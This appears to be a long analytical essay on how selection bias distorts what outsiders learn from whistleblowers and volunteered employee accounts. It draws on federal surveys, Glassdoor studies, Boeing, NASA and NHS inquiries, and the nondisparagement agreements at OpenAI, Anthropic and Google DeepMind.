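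This wasn't an experiment, and federal employees who are indifferent to a cash award are probably imagining much less than $46.7 million. Still, if a large payment for speaking makes employees speak more, a large payment for keeping quiet very likely makes them speak less. Most lab employees face the second kind. Beri and Baker found some support for the idea that rewards work, but only four of their 30 whistleblowers had used a legal route that could have paid them.

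The 17% figure also means that employees were not the first to expose five out of six of these frauds, although some of them must have known. Dyck and colleagues concede that a few may have secretly tipped off the journalist or regulator who got the credit. So at these companies, the lack of an employee whistleblower did not mean that nothing was wrong.

### Famous whistleblowers are a selected group

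Everyone in the corporate study worked for a company whose alleged fraud came out and led to a serious lawsuit, so the study doesn't cover frauds that stayed hidden. Dyck and colleagues also note that the whistleblowers had weighed the likely harm to themselves and decided to go ahead, so their experience will tend to understate the harm facing people who decided against it.

Fame is another selection effect. Sherron Watkins is widely known as the Enron whistleblower, but Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, because they wanted to identify whoever first brought the scandal to light rather than whoever became best known for it.

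Beri and Baker chose their 30 cases at random, but from published lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases span 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries. The typical whistleblower in the sample was about 45, well educated and doing well in a large organisation. At least 90% were insiders, and at least 77% of the sample first raised the alarm while still employed. Half told someone inside the organisation first, but at least 83% eventually went outside it.

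The picture of whistleblowing changes a good deal with the way researchers find their whistleblowers.

| Group | Anonymity | Reprisals |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of federal staff, 2010 | 57% of reporters stayed unidentified | 36% of those identified perceived a reprisal or a threat |
| Employees who exposed large corporate frauds | 45% did not identify themselves | 82% of those named alleged that they lost their job, quit under duress or had their duties changed |
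| Famous whistleblowers | 13% sought anonymity | 57–67% suffered retaliation |

The rows measure slightly different things. But a reader who knew only the last two would think that reprisals are the normal result of speaking up, which may be wrong for the much larger number of people who quietly tell a manager about a problem. Serious accusations probably provoke harsher reactions. A whistleblower who loses everything also makes a better story, and so is more likely to get on a list. Beri and Baker accept that this kind of selection affects anonymity, since they think well-known cases are less likely to involve an anonymous source.

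Collections of AI cases have the same weakness. In 2026 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, reviewed more than 70 cases and published six about named whistleblowers in AI and big technology companies and sixteen about anonymous ones. All six named people had tried internal channels first, and the company changed something in each of their cases. This doesn't show that speaking up usually works, because cases where nothing happened are harder to find and less inspiring to publish. AIWI also reports, more reliably, that the anonymous disclosures it found in the past year far outnumbered the named ones. If this holds more widely, outsiders increasingly depend on people whose rank, motives and tenure they cannot check.

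### Fear and futility

In an influential theoretical article from 2000, Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken sought to explain why employees who see a problem keep quiet, a pattern they called organisational silence. They argued that employees can come to share a belief that raising problems is dangerous, pointless, or both. Managers encourage this belief when they react badly to criticism or assume that they know best. Once the belief has spread, even a new employee with no bad experiences may learn to say nothing.

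The Merit Systems Protection Board asked all the federal employees in its 2010 survey what would affect a decision to report wrongdoing. More would be influenced by a belief that nothing would be done to stop it (54%) than by a fear of being suspended, demoted or fired (37%). The most common worry was whether they had enough proof (74%), and 58% would worry that the problem wasn't serious enough. These answers are about an imagined situation, so they have the weakness that Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran identified. Employees may also find it easier to admit to doubting management than to being afraid of it.

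Fear and futility could have opposite effects on whether employees speak publicly. Someone who fears reprisals will keep quiet inside and outside the lab, or speak anonymously, while someone who merely thinks managers won't listen has a reason to go to a journalist instead. A lab with a useless internal reporting system might therefore produce more public critics than one where people are frightened, even if the second lab has worse problems.

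### What AI company staff say about reporting concerns

There is little evidence from the labs themselves, and nearly all of it comes from volunteers. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, draws on interviews with current and former insiders. Many of them did not know about, understand or trust their company's reporting system. Some expected a report to achieve nothing or to make their working life harder. One expected subtle, indirect consequences rather than dismissal, and another found it uncomfortable even to ask how the procedure worked.

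AIWI had earlier surveyed employees of frontier developers. Most respondents did not know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy, according to *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast with AIWI's founder, Karl Koch. About half doubted their ability to judge whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern, which resembles the federal employees' worry about proof. People who answer a survey from a whistleblower support group are unlikely to be typical, but the direction of the bias is unclear. They may be more worried than their colleagues, but they may also know more about whistleblowing policies, in which case even fewer employees overall would know whether their company has one.

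AIWI has since opened an anonymous survey, approved by Coventry University's ethics board, to any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta. It asks what concerns people have, how they evaluate them and what stops them from speaking. Every question is optional, including which company the respondent works for, and AIWI plans to detect impostors partly with trivial questions that only insiders could answer. These precautions should make nervous people more willing to take part, but they make it difficult to calculate a response rate for any one lab. The promised report could provide a lot of information about the kinds of obstacles staff face without establishing how common they are.

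*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) is the weakest source here but has the most striking figure. It reports a poll by the Movchan Agency in which 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% mentioned being blacklisted in the industry and 40% mentioned losing equity or vesting.

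The poll's headline is about safety, but the question also covered concerns about capability and accuracy. The 82% includes anyone who had ever kept quiet, even an engineer who raised nine objections and withheld the tenth. "AI workers" is also a much wider group than the staff of frontier labs. The poll is reasonable evidence that some people in the industry fear for their equity, but poor evidence of how many at OpenAI or Anthropic do. It also found that 72% would personally support a memorandum to pause AI capability, though far fewer would probably sign one, since people often don't act on their intentions.

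### How far this applies to AI labs

High pay has an ambiguous effect. Among federal employees, the better paid were more likely to blow the whistle, but their salaries didn't depend on how investors valued the agency. At a lab, a damaging disclosure may lower the value of colleagues' shares as well as the speaker's own, and an employee willing to risk their own shares might still hesitate to harm their colleagues. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) cites research suggesting that people are more prone to dishonesty as a group when they share the rewards, and suggests that a rise in a lab's market value could be such a reward.

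Scarce skills should make leading researchers bolder than civil servants because they can find another job more easily, though they have few employers to choose from. Beri and Baker describe AI as a relatively tight-knit industry and expect whistleblowers in it to face serious social consequences. In the cases they studied, social pressure was a deterrent for 47% to 77% of the whistleblowers, about as common as fear of retaliation.

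Lab employees differ most from the people in this research in what they worry about. Nearly all the research concerns wrongdoing that has already happened and usually breaks a rule, such as fraud, theft or waste. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that the risks behind the 2024 open letter from OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff were not yet illegal. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy, which may not break any law.

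An accountant who finds a false invoice can show it to someone, but an engineer who thinks a lab tested a model too hastily has a judgement about what might happen, and colleagues who saw the same results may sincerely disagree. If three quarters of federal employees would worry about having enough proof of ordinary wrongdoing, that worry is probably stronger at a lab, and it will deter the least certain employees first. The critics who go public are therefore likely to sound surer of the danger than most colleagues who share their concerns.

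## Volunteered accounts compared with surveys of a whole workforce

The simplest test of how misleading volunteered opinions are is to survey the rest of the workforce and compare the answers. Researchers have come close to this with employer reviews, where they could control who answered. Inquiries at Boeing, NASA and England's National Health Service (NHS) allow a much rougher comparison, but they cover workplaces where speaking up could end people's careers.

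### Volunteered and prompted reviews

Glassdoor is a website where employees rate their employers from one to five stars. Anyone can post a review unprompted, but under the site's "give to get" rule, first-time visitors who have looked at three items must contribute something before they can see more. *Incentives can reduce bias in online employer reviews* (Marinescu, Klein and colleagues) compares voluntary reviews with those written to get past this barrier, using 188,623 reviews that US employees gave their current employers between 2013 and 2016.

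| Rating | Prompted reviews | Voluntary reviews |
|---|---|---|
| One star | 6.4% | 8.3% |
| Two to four stars | 67.4% | 60.8% |
| Five stars | 26.2% | 30.9% |

After adjusting for age, sex, education, tenure and employer size, the researchers found that voluntary reviews were 1.4 percentage points more likely to give one star and 4.3 points more likely to give five. They attribute this to people preferring to share experiences that stirred some emotion. Without the barrier, someone with a tolerable job has little reason to write about it.

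If the prompted reviews are a fair benchmark, the table also gives a rough speaking ratio. Employees who would give one star were about 1.4 times as likely to volunteer a review as those who would give a middling rating, and employees who would give five stars were about 1.3 times as likely. The ratio between the least and most satisfied is therefore only about 1.1, so almost all of the distortion comes from middling ratings being underrepresented.

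This is why voluntary reviews were, on average, only 0.035 stars higher after the same adjustments. Similarly, a reader who averages a furious resignation letter and a glowing podcast interview might get the average mood of a lab about right but still badly overestimate how many of its staff feel strongly either way.

Even the direction of the small remaining bias is uncertain. *Give to Get* (Chamberlain, 2017) compared more than 116,000 Glassdoor reviews from the same years, using a statistically matched control group. Prompting cut one-star reviews by 3.6 points and five-star reviews by 2.1, which implies that volunteers were slightly more negative than prompted reviewers. Marinescu and colleagues, including Chamberlain, found that volunteers were slightly more positive. Because two analyses of the same website disagree, the direction can't be guessed with confidence from a dozen public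 statements about an AI company.

### An experiment with compulsory reviews

People who hit Glassdoor's barrier had still chosen to visit Glassdoor, so the prompted reviews are an imperfect benchmark. To get a better one, Marinescu and colleagues recruited 639 people with ordinary jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and paid them $0.20 each. They randomly assigned some to a group that had to review their main employer to be paid, and nobody in that group dropped out. The others could decline and still be paid, though some of them got an extra reason to write a review.

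| Group | Share who wrote a review | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory, no incentive | 100% | 4.02 |
| Voluntary, no incentive | 66.7% | 3.44 |
| Voluntary, $0.15 extra | 83.9% | 3.72 |
| Voluntary, told that reviews help others | 81.5% | 4.07 |

Volunteers who were offered no incentive rated their employers 0.57 stars lower than people who had to answer. That gap is large given that two thirds of those invited took part. Selection could have a much larger effect at a lab where only a dozen people out of thousands speak publicly.

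The exact figure is not very reliable, though, because it compares only 36 volunteers with 54 people who were required to answer, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.0 stars. Selection also can't explain all of the difference. Even if all 18 people who declined would have given five stars, the whole voluntary group would have averaged 3.96, still below the compulsory group's 4.02. Either chance put somewhat happier people in the compulsory group, or being required to answer led people to write kinder reviews.

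The researchers concluded that the larger payment and the appeal to help others both reduced the bias. The evidence that the payment helped is weak, because the remaining gap of 0.3 stars is too uncertain to distinguish from zero or from the original gap. An extra $0.05 produced almost the same average rating as $0.15 without persuading more people to take part, so chance probably played a part there too. The appeal's success is a little odd because it came from two effects that roughly cancelled. The appeal lowered ratings by about 0.33 stars among people who had to answer, perhaps because they did not want to mislead a stranger into taking a bad job. Among people who had a choice, it also drew in more satisfied reviewers.

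In this draft, volunteers in the experiment leaned negative, whereas volunteers on Glassdoor leaned towards both extremes. Marinescu and colleagues suggest that employers may encourage satisfied staff to post on Glassdoor, which they could not do in the experiment. But the abstract of the published version, *Incentives Can Reduce Bias in Online Employer Reviews*, describes voluntary reviews in the experiment as more extreme and doesn't mention a negative lean. There is therefore better evidence that volunteers over-represent strong opinions than there is for the half-star gap.

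Volunteered accounts also differ by platform. *How Verification Mechanisms Alter Cultural Signals in Employer Reviews* (2025) compares about 275,000 Glassdoor reviews with 29,000 from Blind, an anonymous forum that checks where its users work. Five-star reviews made up 37.7% of reviews on Glassdoor and 22.0% on Blind. Across all companies, one- and two-star reviews were also rarer on Blind (10.3% against 12.9%), but for Amazon they were more common there (18.5% against 15.0%). A correction based on one company could therefore make the estimate for another less accurate.

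None of these numbers applies directly to AI labs. Rating an employer takes a minute and rarely puts anyone's shares or career at risk, so who writes a review depends mostly on motivation. Differences in motivation alone are enough to make the reviews unrepresentative of the workforce, even without pressure from contracts or money.

### Boeing

After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, several Boeing employees publicly accused the company of putting production ahead of safety. Ed Pierson, a former senior manager at the 737 factory, told Congress in 2019 that he had warned Boeing's leaders that schedule pressure and exhaustion were making the factory unsafe. Sam Salehpour, a quality engineer, told a Senate subcommittee in April 2024 that managers had retaliated after he raised concerns about gaps in the 787's fuselage. Boeing defended the safety of the 787.

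Congress had meanwhile ordered an outside review of Boeing's safety culture, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, chose the experts. They began work in March 2023 and reported in February 2024, two months before Salehpour testified. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* drew on more than 4,000 pages of company documents, seven surveys by Boeing and two of its unions, and over 250 interviews. The experts spoke for at least an hour each with FAA staff and with Boeing employees from six locations, from line workers to a board member.

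The panel found that some employees hesitated to report safety concerns because they feared retaliation. It noted that managers who decided pay, promotions and discipline could also end up investigating reports from their own part of the company, which may explain the fear. Employees also doubted that Speak Up, Boeing's internal reporting system, was anonymous, and they often did not hear what came of their reports.

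The panel looked especially closely at the more than 1,000 Boeing employees who carry out inspections and approve designs on the FAA's behalf. Boeing had reorganised this group to protect its independence, and the panel thought the change had reduced opportunities for retaliation. But retaliation was still possible through pay and furlough rankings, and some of these employees reported changes to their assignments that they hadn't requested after they raised concerns.

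This supports the whistleblowers' claim that employees had reason to worry about retaliation. But employees generally preferred telling their manager about a safety problem to using any formal system, which suggests most of them were not terrified of their managers. The panel worried that nobody systematically recorded or followed up these conversations.

The review doesn't give the percentage of employees who shared Salehpour's experience, so readers can't tell whether it was fifty people or ten thousand. The panel sorted survey answers into positive and negative and analysed them mostly qualitatively, and its account of its methods gives no response rates. It wrote that "some" employees feared retaliation, and used "a majority" only for the interviewed employees who had a poor grasp of the company's safety-culture concepts. The panel also didn't test the claims about the 787's fuselage,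 since Congress had not asked it to investigate particular incidents.

The interviews had their own selection and candour problems. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, and some panel members felt that employees treated the exercise as an audit. Both would tend to make people guarded, so interviewees may have underreported retaliation. The union surveys could overstate it, because unions negotiate with the company. The FAA accepted all 53 recommendations, including 44 addressed to Boeing alone, in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), but that doesn't show how widespread the problems were.

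### NASA after Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of foam had struck the wing during launch. Engineers wanted satellite pictures of the damage but never raised this at key meetings or with the manager in charge of the flight, according to The Seattle Times' *NASA vows to change its culture of silence* (2003). They had shared their worries by email but lacked the data to prove their case. The sociologist Diane Vaughan told investigators that "intuition and hunch didn't carry any weight", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Retooling NASA's culture*.

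These engineers are an imperfect comparison for AI whistleblowers, because the public learned of their concerns through the accident investigation. Still, their experience suggested that NASA staff found it hard to raise safety concerns with their superiors, and NASA later asked the rest of its workforce about this.

In February 2004 NASA hired a consulting firm, Behavioral Science Technology (BST), to survey all its civil servants and the staff of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. BST's *Assessment and Plan for Organizational Culture Change at NASA* (2004) gives response rates of 45.2% for the civil servants and only 14.4% for the laboratory. Government Executive's *Earth to Managers* (2004) puts the number of civil servants who responded at about 8,350. Contractors, who worked alongside NASA's staff and were an important part of its culture, did not take part.

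BST compared NASA's scores with those of 222 other organisations that had used its survey. NASA was at the 98th percentile for employees' willingness to speak up to a co-worker about safety, but at the 62nd for communication with superiors about safety, its second-lowest result. Its lowest result was the 46th percentile, for whether employees felt that the organisation cared about them.

So the survey partly supported the engineers' story. Talking to superiors was a relative weakness, but NASA still did better on it than most of the comparison group, and the average score was about 3.8 out of 5, where 4 means "agree". Government Executive nevertheless reported that space agency workers "still are afraid to speak up about safety". Some certainly were, but a reader of the magazine would probably not have guessed that the average answer was just short of "agree".

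Answers also depended on rank, as a sample of BST's scores shows.

| Scale, out of 5 | Executive leaders | Staff without management duties | Technicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management's credibility | 3.79 | 3.28 | 2.98 |
| Organisation's concern for staff | 3.82 | 3.07 | 2.96 |
| Value placed on safety | 4.21 | 3.89 | 3.76 |
| Communication with superiors about safety | 3.89 | 3.74 | 3.75 |

The last two columns overlap because one classifies people by role and the other by occupation. If NASA had picked its leaders to describe the culture to journalists, the leaders could have sincerely given a more favorable account than its technicians would have. The same could happen at an AI lab whose executives give most of the interviews.

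### The people who did not answer

More than half of NASA's civil servants didn't complete the survey, and BST checked for bias in two ways. It compared the respondents with the whole workforce and found them demographically similar. It also compared the first 10% of responses with the last 10%, reasoning that people who needed several reminders are more like those who never answered. The early respondents rated management's credibility slightly lower, and BST found no other significant differences.

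Neither check is conclusive. The Census Bureau's vaccine survey was inaccurate despite matching demographics, and people who respond after a reminder may differ from those who never trust the survey. A better clue comes from the roughly 200 respondents (2.6%) who wouldn't name their unit. They scored lower on every scale, by 0.25 points on average and by 0.41 on management's credibility. BST reasonably inferred that they feared the consequences of honest answers, and that others with the same fear may not have responded.

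If everyone who didn't respond was as unhappy as these 200, NASA's overall score for management's credibility would fall from 3.33 to about 3.11, and its score for communication with superiors would fall by about 0.14 if the average gap applied. That would not turn a mildly positive average into a negative one. Even without knowing anything about the missing people, an outsider can work out how different they would have to be to reverse the result. This calculation isn't useful with a handful of public critics, because nearly everyone is missing.

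If the correlation between people's opinions and whether they take part were the same in both cases, then by Meng's identity the error at NASA's response rate would be about an eighth of the error when 14 people in 1,000 speak.

Interviews did not remove people's fear of speaking openly, either. BST interviewed more than 120 people at three NASA sites, seeing senior managers individually and other staff in groups. More than once, someone stayed behind after a group session to talk privately about barriers to communication, or left a note. A transcript of the group discussion would not have included these views, which were what BST was trying to find.

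Staff answered the survey in February 2004, after NASA had spent a year telling people to speak up, so their answers can't establish how easy it was to do so in January 2003, before the loss of Columbia. Staff on the space shuttle programme gave communication with superiors a relatively high 3.95, which BST thought might reflect the attention the subject had received since the accident.

BST later ran a follow-up survey and found "solid, measurable progress", according to SpaceNews' *BST project leaders discuss their new NASA report/survey*. The firm was also under contract to produce that progress, so it had an interest in the result. *Work Remains for NASA's Culture Change* reports that Sharon Thomas, a technical assistant on the International Space Station programme, told managers at a conference that the improvements did not necessarily reach staff below management. Thomas and BST could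 both have been right, since an average can rise while some groups see little change.

### The NHS and Mid Staffordshire

Stafford Hospital, run by the Mid Staffordshire NHS trust, became notorious for the neglect of patients in the late 2000s. Helene Donnelly, a nurse in its emergency department, repeatedly reported that care was poor and waiting times were being falsified, and she faced hostility from colleagues. In 2013, the public inquiry led by the barrister Robert Francis supported her account on two points, finding serious failings in the trust's care and a culture in which staff concerns went unheeded.

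England's annual NHS Staff Survey now asks staff directly about raising concerns. In 2023 about 707,000 people answered, a response rate of 48%. About 62% agreed that they felt safe to speak up about anything that concerned them, but only about 50% were confident that their organisation would address the concern. As among US federal employees, doubt that anything would happen was more common than fear. The remaining 38% on the safety question includes people who gave a neutral answer, so not all of them said they felt unsafe.

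The question about feeling safe to speak up dates only from 2020, so these results can't be used to check what Donnelly said about Stafford a decade earlier, as the inquiry did. The survey is more useful for judging how far one hospital's experience might extend to others. It suggests that reluctance to speak up is common across the NHS, but it doesn't show that neglect on the scale of Stafford's is common too.

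A national average could also look acceptable while one emergency department was in serious trouble. The same applies to a company-wide score at an AI lab. If a lab has 5,000 employees and a safety team of 50, everyone on the team could be alarmed and they would still be only 1% of the staff.

### What a majority may not know

Boeing, NASA and Stafford Hospital all received exceptional scrutiny because something had gone badly wrong, so they are a biased test of whether dissenters are reliable. Employees who predict a disaster that never happens rarely get a public inquiry, so counting famous cases will exaggerate how often dissenters turn out to be right. A fair estimate would require a sample of workplaces chosen before anyone knew how their disputes ended.

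A survey can also measure opinion accurately and still miss a danger. In 2003, the year Columbia was lost, a survey by the US government's personnel office ranked NASA as the best place to work in the federal government. Most NASA employees worked on other things and had no special knowledge of the foam that hit the shuttle's wing, so they could truthfully report good teamwork and interesting work even though a few engineers were right to worry about the damage.

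If 30 NASA employees had known of a serious hazard and 45% of them had answered a survey like BST's, they would have made up about 14 of the 8,350 respondents. If all 14 had given the lowest possible score where they would otherwise have agreed that NASA valued safety, the agency's average would have fallen by about 0.005 points, too little for any reader or statistical test to detect.

A favourable survey is weak evidence against a claim that a particular incident occurred. If 90% of a lab's staff say that it tests its models carefully, but only 5% have ever seen the tests, the survey mainly measures trust in the people who run them. An evaluator who reports that the lab skipped a particular test may be the only person in the dispute with direct knowledge. But if the same evaluator adds that "everyone here is worried", the survey is better evidence on that point, even if half the staff did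 not respond.

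## Exit agreements, confidentiality terms and legal protections

The NASA and NHS surveys measured how safe people felt speaking up where they still worked, but the best-documented restraint on speech at an AI lab applied to people who were leaving. For several years, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and told them their shares depended on signing.

### What OpenAI's leavers signed

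The promise was part of a general release, a contract in which a departing employee gives up legal claims against the employer. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the main terms. Signatories agreed not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. They also agreed to keep the contract's terms secret forever and accepted liability for all the damages OpenAI might incur if they broke these promises.

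The secrecy term made the silence of former OpenAI employees easy to misread, because it barred them from saying that a contract prevented them from commenting. Someone bound only by a nondisparagement clause could have told a journalist about the restriction, and the journalist would have known to read nothing into their silence.

Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed the agreement in May 2024, when several important staff had just resigned and outsiders were guessing why. According to her report, as quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, the agreement banned signatories from criticism for life, and even acknowledging that it existed would violate it.

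A second report by Piper, a few days later, explained how OpenAI got people to sign. Its separation letters required anyone with vested equity to sign a release within 60 days to keep it, so OpenAI was threatening to take back pay that people had already earned. In two cases, people had only seven days to sign, which left little time to find a lawyer. When one employee asked for another week, a company representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within seven days.

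Another employee declined to sign and sought legal advice. OpenAI then stopped saying it could cancel his equity and said instead that it could prevent him from selling it. Without access to tender offers, he couldn't have turned his shares into money.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied publicly the day after the first report. He said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the provision should not have been in any document, and that he had not known about it. But Business Insider noted that Vox's second report included incorporation documents from April 2023 with Altman's signature, and Gizmodo noted that other senior executives had also signed documents that put leavers' equity at risk. Altman's signature doesn't prove that he read the provision. What he knew, though, matters much less for interpreting former employees' silence than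 what those employees believed.

It isn't very reassuring that OpenAI never took back any equity. If nearly everyone signs an exit agreement and keeps quiet, the company has no reason to carry out its threat.

On 23 May 2024, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed its exit paperwork. It also said it would remove the nondisparagement terms from that paperwork and release former employees from them, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

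A mutual provision also binds the company not to criticise the departing employee. Senior people are the most likely to have the bargaining power to get one. Piper said that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, had such an agreement, and thought that the Anthropic leaders who had come from OpenAI probably did too. The release therefore freed ordinary researchers to criticise OpenAI, but some of the people who had worked most closely with Altman probably remained bound.

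### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo, who worked on OpenAI's governance team, left in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement. According to TIME, he believed that refusing would cost him millions of dollars. In an online discussion, he estimated that the equity he would lose was at least 85% of his family's net worth.

He wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI in future, though he had no particular accusation in mind and was a little scared of media attention. He was still bound by a confidentiality agreement from when he joined, so he could not reveal internal information.

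OpenAI's later promise covered people who had not signed, so if the company kept its word, Kokotajlo did not lose his equity. But he expected to lose it when he decided not to sign, and few people in his position would do the same.

The cost of refusing also depends on what else a person owns. Someone with $2 million in OpenAI equity would give up a sixth of their wealth if they had $10 million elsewhere, but 85% if they had $350,000 elsewhere. The people who refuse are therefore likely to be unusually rich or unusually determined, so their views are a poor guide to what the average leaver thought.

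Like Kokotajlo, former employees Gretchen Krueger, Cullen O'Keefe and Evan Hubinger had no nondisparagement obligation, according to the LessWrong post. They either had not signed one or had not been asked to by OpenAI. One person who replied to the post had left before the vesting cliff, and so had no vested equity for OpenAI to threaten.

### An attempt to count the silenced

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimates from its incomplete list of former OpenAI staff that more than 500 people may have signed the non-disparagement agreement. Only five of them had publicly reported being released from it.

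The figure of 500 is closer to a count of former employees than a count of signatures, since nobody outside OpenAI knew how many people had signed. The post originally named a number of people in AI policy and safety evaluation as possibly bound. Three of them replied that they had never signed, and a fourth had signed but had recently been released. We can't infer the error rate for the whole list from these corrections, but they show that not every former employee was bound.

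The LessWrong post proposed a way to find out more, modelled on the warrant canary. Some internet and telephone companies publish a statement that the government has never secretly ordered them to hand over customers' data. If such an order arrives, the company can't mention it but can delete the statement, and customers who notice can infer that it has received one. The post similarly asked former OpenAI employees who were free to criticise the company to say so. If some announce that OpenAI has released them, the silence of others becomes more suspicious.

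How suspicious it becomes depends on how many of the people free to speak do so. Suppose 500 people signed and OpenAI later released 450 of them.

| Released people who say so | People who stay silent | Share of the silent who are still bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 10% |
| 5 | 495 | 10.1% |
| 360 (80%) | 140 | 36% |
| 450 (all) | 50 | 100% |

Readers could infer almost nothing about anyone else from the canary's five announcements. OpenAI might have released very few people, as the post suggested, or it might have released nearly everyone, most of whom hadn't bothered to say so.

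Piper, who joined the discussion, was confident that the second explanation was right. About half a dozen former employees whom Piper had interviewed before the release all later reported being released, many others confirmed the same, and nobody reported being left out. If OpenAI had released only half of its former staff, the chance that six randomly chosen people would all be among them is about 1.6%. If it had released 90%, the chance is 53%. Piper's evidence therefore makes a mostly fictitious release very unlikely, but it can't rule out that OpenAI quietly left out a small group. (The six were not a random sample, either, since they were people willing to talk to a journalist.)

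Released employees also had ordinary reasons to say nothing. One former employee received an email that cancelled the nondisparagement clause but apparently not the promise to keep the agreement secret, so they asked OpenAI for permission before mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, another released former employee, suggested that some people saw remaining legal risks or were still deciding what to say. Others didn't want to be associated with a controversy or had no wish to criticise OpenAI.

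### Did the clause matter as much as it seemed?

Hilton thought the post exaggerated what the agreement prohibited. Besides banning disparagement, the agreement barred signatories from interfering with OpenAI's relationships with employees, suppliers, investors and others. According to the post, this forbade any action that might make the company less valuable, which could include working on regulation. Hilton read it as a narrower ban on poaching OpenAI's business relationships. The post now includes a note conceding that Hilton might be right.

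The language is vague enough to support either reading, and a departing employee with seven days to decide could not know which one a court would prefer. More importantly, Hilton argued that suing someone over a reasonable criticism would have looked terrible for OpenAI, so the contract's effect depended on how constrained people felt. Some may have felt very constrained, while others may never have noticed the clause. Hilton, who disclosed a financial interest in the company, still considered OpenAI's wide use of these agreements highly inappropriate.

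Beth Barnes, then head of research at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had signed the agreement when leaving OpenAI. Barnes could not remember making any decision out of concern about its financial penalties, and had assumed that it didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism. But Barnes felt unable to criticise labs openly, and thought three other things mattered more than the agreement.

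Confidentiality is the most obvious constraint. It already rules out criticism based on what an employee saw inside the company, so a nondisparagement clause makes a difference only to criticism based on public information. Barnes also pointed to the informal power of labs, which can become less willing to collaborate with a critic, enforce confidentiality more strictly against them, or make life harder for the critic's friends who still work there. Another constraint is that many researchers want people to see them as neutral experts.

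These pressures probably most affect former employees whose job is now to test or regulate AI, because they need both access to the labs and a reputation for fairness. Their opinions would also be among the most useful.

Barnes is only one person, and made an unusual binding pledge in 2021 to donate 80% of any OpenAI equity. Someone who expected to keep all of it might rank the pressures differently. But accounts from other former employees support Barnes's emphasis on confidentiality. Kokotajlo and William Saunders, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told TIME that broad confidentiality agreements made it risky to speak even without a nondisparagement clause.

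If they are right, OpenAI's release of former employees from non-disparagement terms in May 2024 should have produced more opinions about the company but not much more evidence. That fits the open letter former employees signed in June, whose specific charges Platformer found thin.

Confidentiality also has a better justification than a ban on criticism. Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, objected to the open letter, arguing that safety work requires colleagues to trust each other with secrets. An engineer who has found a way to make a model give instructions for a weapon should be able to discuss it at work without worrying that a colleague will publish it. But that argument doesn't require silence about everything a lab does, and it does nothing to justify banning criticism based on public documents.

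### Anthropic's severance terms

The controversy soon reached Anthropic, whose co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in the summer of 2024 that the company had routinely included nondisparagement terms in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the US. He said that Anthropic had never tied these terms to vested equity and had been removing them since 1 June. He also said that people who had already signed could say so, and that the company would not enforce the terms against anyone who raised safety concerns.

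McCandlish also expressed regret that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether signatories could disclose them. A former employee replied that theirs had been clear, because it explicitly prohibited any mention of the agreement. McCandlish then said Anthropic was not claiming that it had never offered a secret nondisparagement agreement. The former employee later reported that Anthropic had released them completely from their agreement.

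People leaving Anthropic had much less to lose by refusing to sign than people leaving OpenAI. Companies typically offer severance pay, often worth a few weeks' or months' salary, to people they dismiss or lay off. Someone who turned it down would lose that money but keep their vested shares. But people who have just lost their jobs are probably more critical of the company than those who resign to do something else. Severance terms may therefore affect relatively few people but keep a disproportionate number of critics from speaking publicly.

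Anthropic later made a broader promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. A 2026 version commits the company not to impose nondisparagement obligations that could discourage job candidates and current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. Any nondisparagement clause must allow the signatory to raise such concerns and to reveal that the clause exists.

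This company policy gives critics of Anthropic's safety practices much more freedom than departing OpenAI employees had before May 2024. It still permits a clause that forbids other criticism, for example of how the company treats its staff, and it doesn't lift the duty of confidentiality. The board can also change the policy.

Anthropic has a separate policy on internal reports, but it covers only suspected breaches of the scaling policy. AIWI points out that reports of other misconduct fall under policies that Anthropic had not published. An engineer who wanted to report such misconduct would have found it harder to check the rules in advance.

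### Google DeepMind's employment contracts

On 3 November 2026, The Washington Post reported that Google DeepMind staff in London were protesting against a nondisparagement clause that would still bind them after they left. According to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026), many had to sign the clause to get the job, and dozens joined an internal discussion where some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*.

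Google staff have petitioned their managers to remove the clause. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reports that Google told the Post it doesn't plan to enforce the clause against people who leave, and that Google has begun to change its new contracts but has not updated the old ones. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that the researchers want Google to change the old agreements.

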